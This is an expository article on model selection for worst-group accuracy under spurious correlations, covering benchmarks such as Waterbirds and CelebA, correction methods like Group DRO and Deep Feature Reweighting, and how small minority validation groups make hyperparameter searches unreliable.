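# Choosing a model for worst-group accuracy when the validation set has few minority examples

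## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the choice of a model

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, and those examples sometimes contain a spurious correlation, which is a link between the label and a feature that does not define it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Such a classifier can be right on the great majority of inputs and consistently wrong on the few where the correlation fails. Several training methods reduce the problem, but each has settings that are usually chosen by comparing the trained models on a validation set. That set may contain only a few dozen examples where the correlation fails, or none.

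The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, which is either water or land. A group is all the examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. These are the minority groups, which are rare because the correlation between class and background does not hold in them.

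Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, averaged over all training examples. In *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a model trained this way correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water in new Waterbirds images, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The background causes this gap. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a similar model on the same birds against a plain grey background, its accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%.

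### Three accuracies that can disagree

Write *a* for the accuracy within one group and *n* for the number of examples in it. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the smallest of the *a*'s. Average group accuracy (AGA) is their plain mean, (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4 for four groups, whatever the sizes of the groups. Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model classifies correctly, (*n*₁*a*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂ + *n*₃*a*₃ + *n*₄*a*₄) / *n*, where the last *n* is the total. The large groups dominate it. Here are invented results for two models on 1,000 images:

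| Group | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 (99%) | 658 (94%) |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 28 (70%) | 36 (90%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 228 (95%) | 216 (90%) |
| **Average accuracy** | | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| **AGA** | | 78.5% | 89.75% |
| **WGA** | | 50% | 85% |

Model A gets 959 images right and Model B gets 927, so A's average accuracy is about three points higher, but its WGA is 35 points lower. A third classifier that used only the background would get all 940 majority images right and all 60 minority images wrong. Its WGA would be zero, but its average accuracy would be 94.0%, still higher than Model B's.

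Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, and later benchmarks do the same. The ordinary model above has an average accuracy of 97.3% under this weighting. Its unweighted accuracy over all test images would be about 86%.

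### What the validation set decides

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's weights, the validation data to make the remaining choices about the model, and the test data to measure how well the final model does once those choices are made.

Many of these choices concern hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) or the strength of a penalty on large weights. A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters. A hyperparameter search trains a model under each of many configurations, computes a selection score for each model on the validation data, and keeps the model with the best score. Early stopping makes a similar choice within a single training run, which makes many passes over the data, called epochs. The model at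 any point in the run is a checkpoint, and early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best score.

Both procedures use the same validation set, and together they can produce a very large number of candidates to compare on it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random configurations for every method, trained each Waterbirds model for 360 epochs, and chose the configuration and epoch together by validation WGA. That makes up to 18,000 candidates for one method on one dataset. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained more than 5,000 models and report that poor selection, even among configurations from carefully chosen ranges, can lower WGA by over 70%.

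### Three correction methods and their settings

A correction method is a training or retraining procedure meant to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. The three methods below differ in where they need group labels, which are annotations of each example's group.

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss over all examples. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. It needs a group label on every training example. Training must also stop short of a perfect fit, because a large network can drive its training loss to nearly zero in every group, and the objective then has nothing left to correct. This happened on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits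 labelled blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training and Group DRO both ended with a test WGA of 41.1%. Group DRO reached 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large network weights and 88.3% with a single epoch of training, so the penalty and the stopping point must be tuned. A third setting is the constant *C* in an adjustment that adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* training examples, because small groups are easier to overfit. On Waterbirds this adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5%, but when *C* was too large the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

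**Just Train Twice**, from Liu and colleagues, doesn't use group labels in training. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, *T*, and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of these examples is repeated many times. An early model relies on the shortcut, so its errors should be rich in minority examples. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors, and the errors included 87.5% of that group. The method requires tuning *T*, the number of repetitions, the learning rate, the weight penalty and the final stopping point. The best values vary a good deal between datasets. After a search, Liu and colleagues chose a *T* of 60 epochs and 100 repetitions for Waterbirds, but a *T* of one epoch and 50 repetitions for CelebA.

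**Deep Feature Reweighting** is based on the observation that an ordinary network learns to recognise the bird as well as the background, but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the rest of the network and retrain only that layer, on data in which all groups are equally large. They take every example of the smallest group in the validation set and draw equally many from each of the others. They repeat the draw ten times and average the resulting weights. The retraining has only one setting to tune, the strength of a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. They fit on one half of the validation set, choose the strength by WGA on the other half, and then refit on the whole set. Retraining also makes WGA less sensitive to the settings of the underlying network. Across eight configurations on Waterbirds, WGA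 ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. A drawback is that the method uses validation examples for training.

### Why average accuracy will not do as the selection score

Average accuracy is a convenient score because it needs no group labels when the validation data resemble the training data. To test the effect of using it, Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice and two other methods that need no group labels in training, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. They tuned each method once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for WGA, then measured the test WGA of the chosen models. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of training examples that currently have the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased towards easy examples and the other trained with more weight on the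 examples that are hard for the biased one.

| Test WGA | Waterbirds, tuned for average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for WGA | CelebA, tuned for average accuracy | CelebA, tuned for WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The smallest difference is 14 points and the largest 53. On both datasets, every correction method tuned for average accuracy did worse than the ordinary model tuned for WGA, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

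Correction usually lowers accuracy somewhat in the large groups. Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 93.3% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 97.3% and 95.6% for the ordinary model. Selecting for average accuracy therefore tends to favor configurations in which the correction has the least effect. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, the conditions under which Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO stops helping.

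Selecting a model by average validation accuracy instead of WGA also hurts methods that train with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets, and when they selected this way, the mean test WGA of every method fell, by between 10.4 and 24.4 points. Group DRO, which uses group labels on all the training data, lost 14.9 points. They conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training. Their ordinary models also suggest that selection matters, reaching a WGA of 79.7% on CelebA, where Liu and colleagues' had reached 47.2%. Both teams selected by WGA, but Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 configurations, whereas Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty. The two set-ups differ in other respects too, so the search may not account for the whole gap. Still, part of a correction method's apparent advantage may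 come from the search used to tune it.

### How many minority examples the benchmarks hold

WGA works as a selection score because it attends to the groups that average accuracy drowns out, and for the same reason it depends on the rarest examples in the validation set. (Substitutes that need no group labels exist, such as accuracy on the worst class.) LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the counts for the standard versions of the datasets:

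| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 |

Kirichenko and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both swap landbirds and waterbirds in their tables of Waterbirds training counts. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. Two text benchmarks often used with these datasets have larger minority groups for validation, the smallest having 613 examples in MultiNLI and 2,111 in the four-group version of CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments,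 the task is to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity.

The Waterbirds column shows more waterbirds on land in the validation set than in the training set, which is four times larger. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, to measure the rare groups properly and compare methods under stable hyperparameters. They could do this only because they composed the images themselves, and they warn that one might expect tuning by WGA to be "more challenging and noisy" with a skewed validation set. If the 1,199 validation images had followed the training proportions, about 14 would have shown a waterbird on land. A single image would then have changed that group's accuracy by seven points, in addition to the sampling error in so small a group.

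CelebA is closer to what a practitioner will encounter, because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set. In Liu and colleagues' test, the ordinary model classified 47.2% of blond men correctly and at least 89.1% of every other group. For a model like that, worst-group accuracy on the validation set is its accuracy on the 182 photographs of blond men, and the other 19,685 photographs don't affect it.

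## Why a few minority examples make the choice unreliable

The 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set are a sample, and a different 182 would have given the same model a somewhat different accuracy. This difference tends to be larger in smaller groups, and with only a dozen images it can exceed the gap between a good configuration and a bad one.

### The error in one group's accuracy

Suppose that a model would classify a share *p* of all possible members of a group correctly, and that the validation set holds an independent random draw of *n* of them. Count each correct example as 1 and each wrong one as 0. One such value has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent values add up, so the number of correct examples has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get an accuracy divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root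 of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a true accuracy of 80% it takes these values:

| Examples in the group | Standard error | Weight of one example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.3 points | 50 points |
| 13 | 11.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 133 (waterbirds on land, Waterbirds validation set) | 3.5 points | 0.75 points |
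| 182 (blond men, CelebA validation set) | 3.0 points | 0.55 points |
| 613 (smallest group, MultiNLI validation set) | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |

Thirteen examples is close to the 14 waterbirds on land that the Waterbirds validation set would contain if it had the training set's proportions. The size of the rest of the validation set does not affect the standard error. The error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of one percentage point would require 1,600 examples.

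With two minority examples, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy is 80% gets these results with probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, where the standard error is estimated by using the measured accuracy in place of the unknown *p*. This works well enough for 182 examples but fails for very small groups, most obviously when a model gets everything right. The measured accuracy is then 100% and the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even if the group has only two images.

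The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible value of *p*. It contains every *p* within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the measured accuracy. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval does not use the bell-curve approximation. It excludes a value of *p* only if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5% at that value. A model with a true accuracy of 15.8% gets two images out of two right 2.5% of the time, so the exact interval for that result starts at 15.8%.

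| Correct | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 1 of 2 | −19% to 119% | 9% to 91% | 1% to 99% |
| 11 of 13 | 65% to 104% | 58% to 96% | 55% to 98% |
| 146 of 182 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 86% |

The exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it has to be wider to guarantee this. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time on average. Either is a sound choice for a small group.

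### Worst-group accuracy comes out too low

WGA is the minimum of several noisy accuracies, so it tends to come from a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of two groups of 13 examples and does better on all the others. The smaller of two numbers equals their mean minus half the difference between them. The expected mean of the two measured accuracies is 80%, but they differ by 12.3 percentage points on average, so the expected minimum is about 74%. With two examples in each group it would be 67%, and with 182 in each about 78%.

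This bias can change the ranking of candidates because it is larger for models whose group accuracies are close together. Suppose two invented models are scored, again with 13 validation examples in each of two minority groups. Model C has a true accuracy of 80% on both groups, and Model D has 76% on one and 95% on the other. Model C's true WGA is four points higher, but its expected validation WGA is 73.9%, against 75.7% for Model D. Model D's weaker group nearly always has the lowest score, so sampling error in its other group rarely affects the result. Selection by validation WGA therefore slightly favours the wrong model on average, even before accounting for chance variation in a particular sample.

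When a model's accuracy is much lower on one group than on the rest, as it is on blond men for an ordinary CelebA model, the bias almost disappears, and the worst-group score has the same standard error as the accuracy on that group.

### Average group accuracy can hang on four images

AGA has no such bias, because the mean of unbiased accuracies is itself unbiased. Its weakness is that it gives each member of a small group a lot of weight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses a validation set of 200 images in groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 for some of its experiments. Each group contributes a quarter of the score. One minority image is half of its group, so it moves AGA by 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5 points. One majority image moves AGA by 1/4 × 1/98, or about 0.26 points, so a minority image counts as much as 49 majority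 images.

The standard error of AGA is the square root of the sum of the four accuracies' variances, divided by four. With true accuracies of 80% in the minority groups and 95% in the majority groups, it is 10 points. That is much smaller than the 28 points for the accuracy of one group of two images, but over 99% of the variance still comes from the four minority images.

### How a search rewards luck

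A hyperparameter search selects the configuration with the highest score, and a noisy score can be high by chance. Suppose a configuration produces a model that depends on the background, so its true accuracy is only 30% in both minority groups. The model has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of classifying all four minority images in the 200-image validation set correctly. With five independent configurations of this kind, the probability that at least one gets all four right is about 4%, but with 200 it is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)²⁰⁰, or about 80%.

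If the lucky model is 99% accurate on the majority groups, its validation AGA is about 99.5%, but its true AGA is 64.5%.

A good model can also score poorly by chance. One with a true accuracy of 90% in both minority groups misclassifies at least one of the four images 34% of the time, and each error lowers its score by 12.5 points. Even if it gets all four right, it may not be chosen. When several candidates do so, only their accuracy on the 196 majority images can separate them, and a model that relies on the background has the advantage on those images.

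If a search includes one such good model and five weak ones, and the weak ones win ties for that reason, the good model ranks first 82% of the time. With 200 weak models, it ranks first only 13% of the time, because it has to get all four images right (a 66% chance) while none of its rivals does (a 20% chance). In this example, a developer who runs the larger search will usually end up with a worse model than one who runs the smaller search.

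A modest increase in the number of examples prevents this kind of failure. With 13 images in each minority group instead of two, the chance that a 30% model gets at least 20 of the 26 right is about one in a million, and it remains small even over 200 attempts. It is still hard to tell fairly good models from slightly better ones.

### Real candidates resemble one another

Unlike the 200 configurations above, real ones do not make their mistakes independently. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how often two models are either both right or both wrong on the same image. For 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average was 85%, compared with 62% for models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes. They also ran a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, training 320 models and taking ten checkpoints from each. The 1,235 checkpoints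 with at least 50% accuracy also agreed far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

The more similar the configurations' mistakes are, the fewer separate chances there are for a lucky result. If all 200 configurations made identical mistakes, they would amount to a single model, and the probability of a perfect result on the four minority images would fall from 80% back to 0.8%.

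A simple intermediate case is more realistic. It builds on an idea that Mania and colleagues use in one of their bounds. Suppose that 20% of minority images are so easy that every configuration gets them right, and that each configuration independently has a 12.5% chance of getting each of the others right. Every configuration still has a true accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, but two configurations now agree on 82.5% of minority images, close to the figure for ImageNet. The probability that at least one of the 200 gets all four images right is about 33%, which is well below 80% but still about forty times the risk with one model.

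Early stopping also adds candidates, because each checkpoint a developer evaluates is another model that could get a lucky score. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually very similar, so 100 epochs count as fewer than 100 independent attempts. If they count as ten, a search over 20 configurations makes 200 attempts, the number used in the calculation above.

The good record of large benchmarks is weak reassurance about small groups. Researchers have compared models on the same public benchmarks for years, and when others collected fresh test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the newer, higher-scoring models still did better. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity between models, but the size of the benchmarks matters at least as much here. They calculate that 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, are enough to measure 257,397 models of typical accuracy to within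 one point, with 95% probability for all of them together, even without allowing for similarity. With only 182 examples, the measured accuracy of a single model whose true accuracy is 80% is off by more than one point about seven times in ten.

If a developer fixes *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* examples, the largest error to expect is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the models at once, gives a 95% margin of 14 points for 50 models on 182 examples. With 18,000 models, the most that Idrissi and colleagues' Waterbirds search could produce, the margin widens to 19 points. With 50 models but only 13 examples in the group, it is 54 points. Some search algorithms choose each new configuration based on earlier scores, and for these the worst-case error is on the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of models. Mania and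 colleagues argue that errors in practice are well below that worst case because the models are similar to one another.

### Overfitting in model selection

The problem in these examples is called overfitting in model selection. It resembles overfitting in training, where a model fits accidents of the training data. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes how a developer can keep improving the selection score after the model's performance on new data has begun to decline.

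They demonstrated it on an artificial problem with two classes of points in the plane, for which they could calculate the true error of any model. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each. On each dataset, they tuned a kernel classifier, whose hyperparameters control how smooth its decision boundary is, by repeatedly adjusting the hyperparameters to lower a cross-validation error. Cross-validation trains on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and rotates the parts. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 adjustments and then began to rise.

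In a second experiment, Cawley and Talbot kept the training set fixed and changed only the validation set. Averaged over 100 validation sets of 64 points, the validation error was very close to the true error at every setting, so it was an essentially unbiased estimate. But individual validation sets led to very different choices, from models much too simple for the data to models that had badly overfitted it. With 256 points, the choices clustered more tightly around the best setting. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias. Bias does not necessarily change which setting scores best, but high variance changes it from sample to sample.

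The effect also appeared on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. One used a single scale for all the input features, and the other used a separate scale for each feature. Because the separate scales could all be equal, the second version's best possible setting was at least as good as the first's. Yet on test data the second version did significantly worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the test error was 16.7% with one scale and 22.8% with 13, although the version with 13 scales had the better selection score. Cawley and Talbot expect the problem to be worst when there is little data and there are many hyperparameters.

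These experiments used the error over all examples, in datasets without marked groups. The argument also applies to group scores because it depends only on the variance of the score. It probably applies more strongly to them, since even Cawley and Talbot's deliberately small validation sets had 64 points, while a minority group may have 13 examples, or only two. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026), a study of learning for many groups at once, also describes the worst-group loss as a high-variance criterion for tuning.

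### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and unrepresentative samples

A small group causes several distinct problems, and they can occur separately.

**The winning candidate's validation score is too high.** If 50 independent candidates all have a true accuracy of exactly 80% on the worst group, the best score among them on 182 examples will average about 87%. On 13 examples, there is a 94% chance that at least one candidate gets everything right. Choosing that candidate does no harm, because all 50 are equally good, but its validation score badly overstates its accuracy. Evaluating it on fresh test data corrects this error.

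**The ranking may be wrong.** If it is, the developer loses a better model that the search discarded. Fresh test data can show that the chosen model is poor, but they do not recover the better one.

The ranking goes wrong more often when the true differences between candidates are small compared with the noise. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation *τ* and the measurement has a standard error *σ*, both roughly bell-shaped. If a candidate scores above the average, its true accuracy is, on average, above the average by only *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of the measured lead. With *τ* at 5 points, that fraction is 74% for a group of 182 images, 17% for a group of 13 and 3% for a group of two. A configuration that scores 20 points above the average on 13 images is therefore, on average, only about three points above it in true accuracy.

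Five points is a plausible value for some methods. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), the best and worst settings of a method with two hyperparameters differed in validation WGA by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars, another image benchmark. Noise in the validation accuracies probably widened these gaps a little. Accuracy measured on a group of 13 examples has a standard error of 11 points, which is larger than the gap on Waterbirds.

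In other searches, WGA varies much more between candidate models. Joshi and colleagues, for example, saw poor choices lower WGA by over 70%. With differences this large, even a crude measurement can rule out the worst models. That may help explain why Just Train Twice kept a high WGA when Liu and colleagues tuned it on validation sets cut to a tenth and a twentieth of their size.

**The examples may not represent their group.** The standard error formula assumes that examples are drawn independently from the whole group. Suppose a hospital's 12 X-rays from a minority group come from four patients, with three images each. A model that gets one image of a patient right will probably get the others right too. If the correlation between the model's results on images of the same patient is 0.5, the 12 images provide as much information as six independent ones, and the standard error at 80% accuracy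 rises from 11.5 to 16.3 points.

Even that correction assumes that the four patients are typical. If all four were imaged on the same scanner, the validation set can't show how the model performs on images from other scanners. Neither intervals nor resampling the same 12 images would reveal this problem.

### How many examples are enough

Zhang and colleagues restate a theorem by Tosh and Hsu (2022) that covers every model in a class and every group in a collection at once. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured loss of every model on every group differs from the true loss by at most

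9 × √( *D* / *n* )

where *n* is the number of examples in the group and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1 turns this into a statement about accuracy. The quantity *D* grows with the variety of the models and groups under consideration and with the confidence required. Since the theorem covers all the models in the class, it still holds after a search has picked one of them.

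The theorem is useful here because it shows that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's own size, *n*, whatever the size of the whole dataset. But its margin is too wide to indicate the actual error in a small group. Even if the variety of models and groups added nothing to *D*, 95% confidence would make *D* at least ln(8/0.05), or about 5.1. The margin would then exceed 100 percentage points for any group with fewer than about 411 examples.

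A sharper answer comes from a narrower task, which is to tell two given models apart. Let their true accuracies on a group be 80% and 85%. The usual standard asks for a test that declares a difference between equally good models only 5% of the time and detects the real difference 80% of the time. The second figure is the power of the test. If each model has its own separate sample, the variance of the difference between the two measured accuracies is (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/*n*, or 0.2875/*n*. The true difference of 0.05 must equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Solving for *n*:

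*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900 examples per model

The number rises with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 80% from 82% would take about 6,000 examples per model.

In a hyperparameter search, however, both models are scored on the same images, so only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference in accuracy. If these make up 10% of the images and the better model is five points more accurate, it alone is right on 7.5% and the other alone is right on 2.5%. The variance of the difference falls to (0.10 − 0.05²)/*n*, or 0.0975/*n*, and about 310 images are enough.

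The saving comes entirely from the similarity of the two models:

| Images on which the models disagree | Examples needed to tell 80% from 85% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 29% (independent mistakes) | about 900 |

Mania and colleagues also mention that such paired comparisons can give tighter bounds than separate intervals for each model. To make one, a developer has to save each model's answer on each validation image, because the two accuracies alone do not show how often the models disagreed. Both models must also have the same worst group. If one does worst on waterbirds on land and the other on landbirds on water, their WGAs come from different images, so the answers behind them cannot be paired.

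By this standard, the smallest groups in the MultiNLI and CivilComments validation sets, with 613 and 2,111 examples, are large enough for the paired comparison at 10% disagreement. CelebA's 182 blond men are too few, and the comparison would detect the five-point difference only about 57% of the time. With 13 images, the test would almost never detect a difference. It needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% standard, even if they all favour the same model, and at a 10% disagreement rate fewer than one sample in a thousand would have that many.

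A developer choosing between two models can accept weaker evidence than a significance test demands. On 182 shared images with 10% disagreement, the model with the true five-point lead scores higher about 98% of the time. On 13 shared images, it scores higher 52% of the time, ties 35% of the time and scores lower 12% of the time. These figures are for a comparison of two models, and each further configuration or checkpoint in the search adds another model that may score well by chance.

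## What happened when validation sets were small

With only a few minority examples, chance can decide which configuration scores best. Experiments on how much this matters have had mixed results. Delzer and Bender found model selection unreliable when each minority group had two validation images. Liu and colleagues cut one validation set to about 60 images and another to about 1,000, and in most cases still chose a good model.

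### Five datasets with very few minority images

Delzer and Bender set out to compare correction methods under the conditions of a typical medical project, where data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. They kept the correlation in the validation data too, because earlier evaluations had often used validation sets with plenty of minority examples. Each of their five image datasets has two classes and one spurious feature:

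| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (computer-generated) | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
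| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature has one value in 98% of the first class and the opposite value in 98% of the second, which creates two minority groups, each with 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the first class is split evenly between the two values and only the second class has the 98-to-2 split, so there is one minority group, again with 8 training and 2 validation images.

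Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images. It is too small to resample in this way, so Delzer and Bender used it as it was, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Its smallest group has 93 training images and should have about 12 for validation, but the reported accuracies don't fit that number. A worst-group accuracy of 54.2% on the validation set requires at least 24 images in the worst group.

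The test sets for the other four datasets are much larger, with 400 images per group for Squares, 1,700 for Camelyon17, 4,850 for CelebA Smiling, and 165 in the smallest group of CelebA Blond. The test results therefore show fairly accurately how good a model chosen with the help of two images was.

For each of the nine dataset versions, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random starting weights and applied every correction method to that network. Before correction, test WGA was below 50% on all nine versions and below 13% on five.

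With only two validation images in each minority group, validation accuracy could be misleading even for these uncorrected networks. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. Its validation AGA was 75.0% and its validation WGA was zero, so it got both images right in one minority group and both wrong in the other. Its test AGA was 55.3%, close to the 50% that a classifier using only the colour cast would achieve. The validation set therefore overstated AGA by almost 20 points before any search for a correction began.

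### Two methods with many settings

Delzer and Bender tuned two of the correction methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, by grid search, which tries combinations of values from a fixed list. Both methods start by locating the spurious feature inside the network. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The developer takes images from one class, labels each with *q* = 1 if it has the spurious feature and *q* = 0 if it does not, and computes the direction in which the activations of these two sets differ. This direction is the concept activation vector, *v*. One way to find it is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights. Another is to calculate a pattern vector from the activations *a*:

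*v* = cov(*a*, *q*) / var(*q*)

**P-ClArC** inserts a step after the chosen layer that removes the differences between images along this direction. With *v* scaled to length 1, and with *z* as the average activation of the images without the feature, it replaces *a* with

*a* − *v*(*v* · *a*) + *v*(*v* · *z*)

Every image then has the same component along *v*, so the later layers cannot use that component to tell the classes apart. Delzer and Bender then trained those layers further.

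**RR-ClArC** leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with an extra penalty:

loss = classification loss + *λ* × (*g* · *v*)²

Here *g* is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. The penalty is large when moving the activations a small step along *v* would change the output a lot. The constant *λ* sets the penalty's strength, and the search covered values from 0.1 to 10 million.

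The search for P-ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the vector, two kinds of vector and three ways of summarising the activations. A full grid would have 156 combinations, and each run produces up to 25 checkpoints. RR-ClArC uses the same vector settings and adds *λ* and the form of the penalty. Some of its runs lasted more than 200 epochs. For both methods, Delzer and Bender kept the configuration and checkpoint with the highest validation AGA.

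They also tested Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which had far fewer settings. For Group DRO, they tried five strengths of the penalty on large weights. DFR's settings were fixed, so they used validation AGA only to decide when to stop.

### What selection found and missed

The test AGA of the selected models, with true group labels, was as follows:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
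|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
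| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

(A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates extra images and did best on six of the nine versions.)

Most of the selected models were better than the uncorrected network, so selection was still useful with two images per minority group. However, the search sometimes missed a better model. To see where this happened, Delzer and Bender compared the validation and test results of the P-ClArC configuration with the best validation AGA at each position in the network.

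On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the search chose to place the projection at layer 1, right after the network's first operation on the image, because validation AGA was highest there. Test AGA was highest at layer 6. Using layer 1 still raised test WGA from 40.6% to 55.8%, but raised test AGA by only 0.9 points. The minority group in the validation set was two photographs of blond men, and the uncorrected network classified one of them correctly. Classifying the other correctly too would have added 12.5 points to validation AGA from that one photograph, far more than the actual gain in test AGA.

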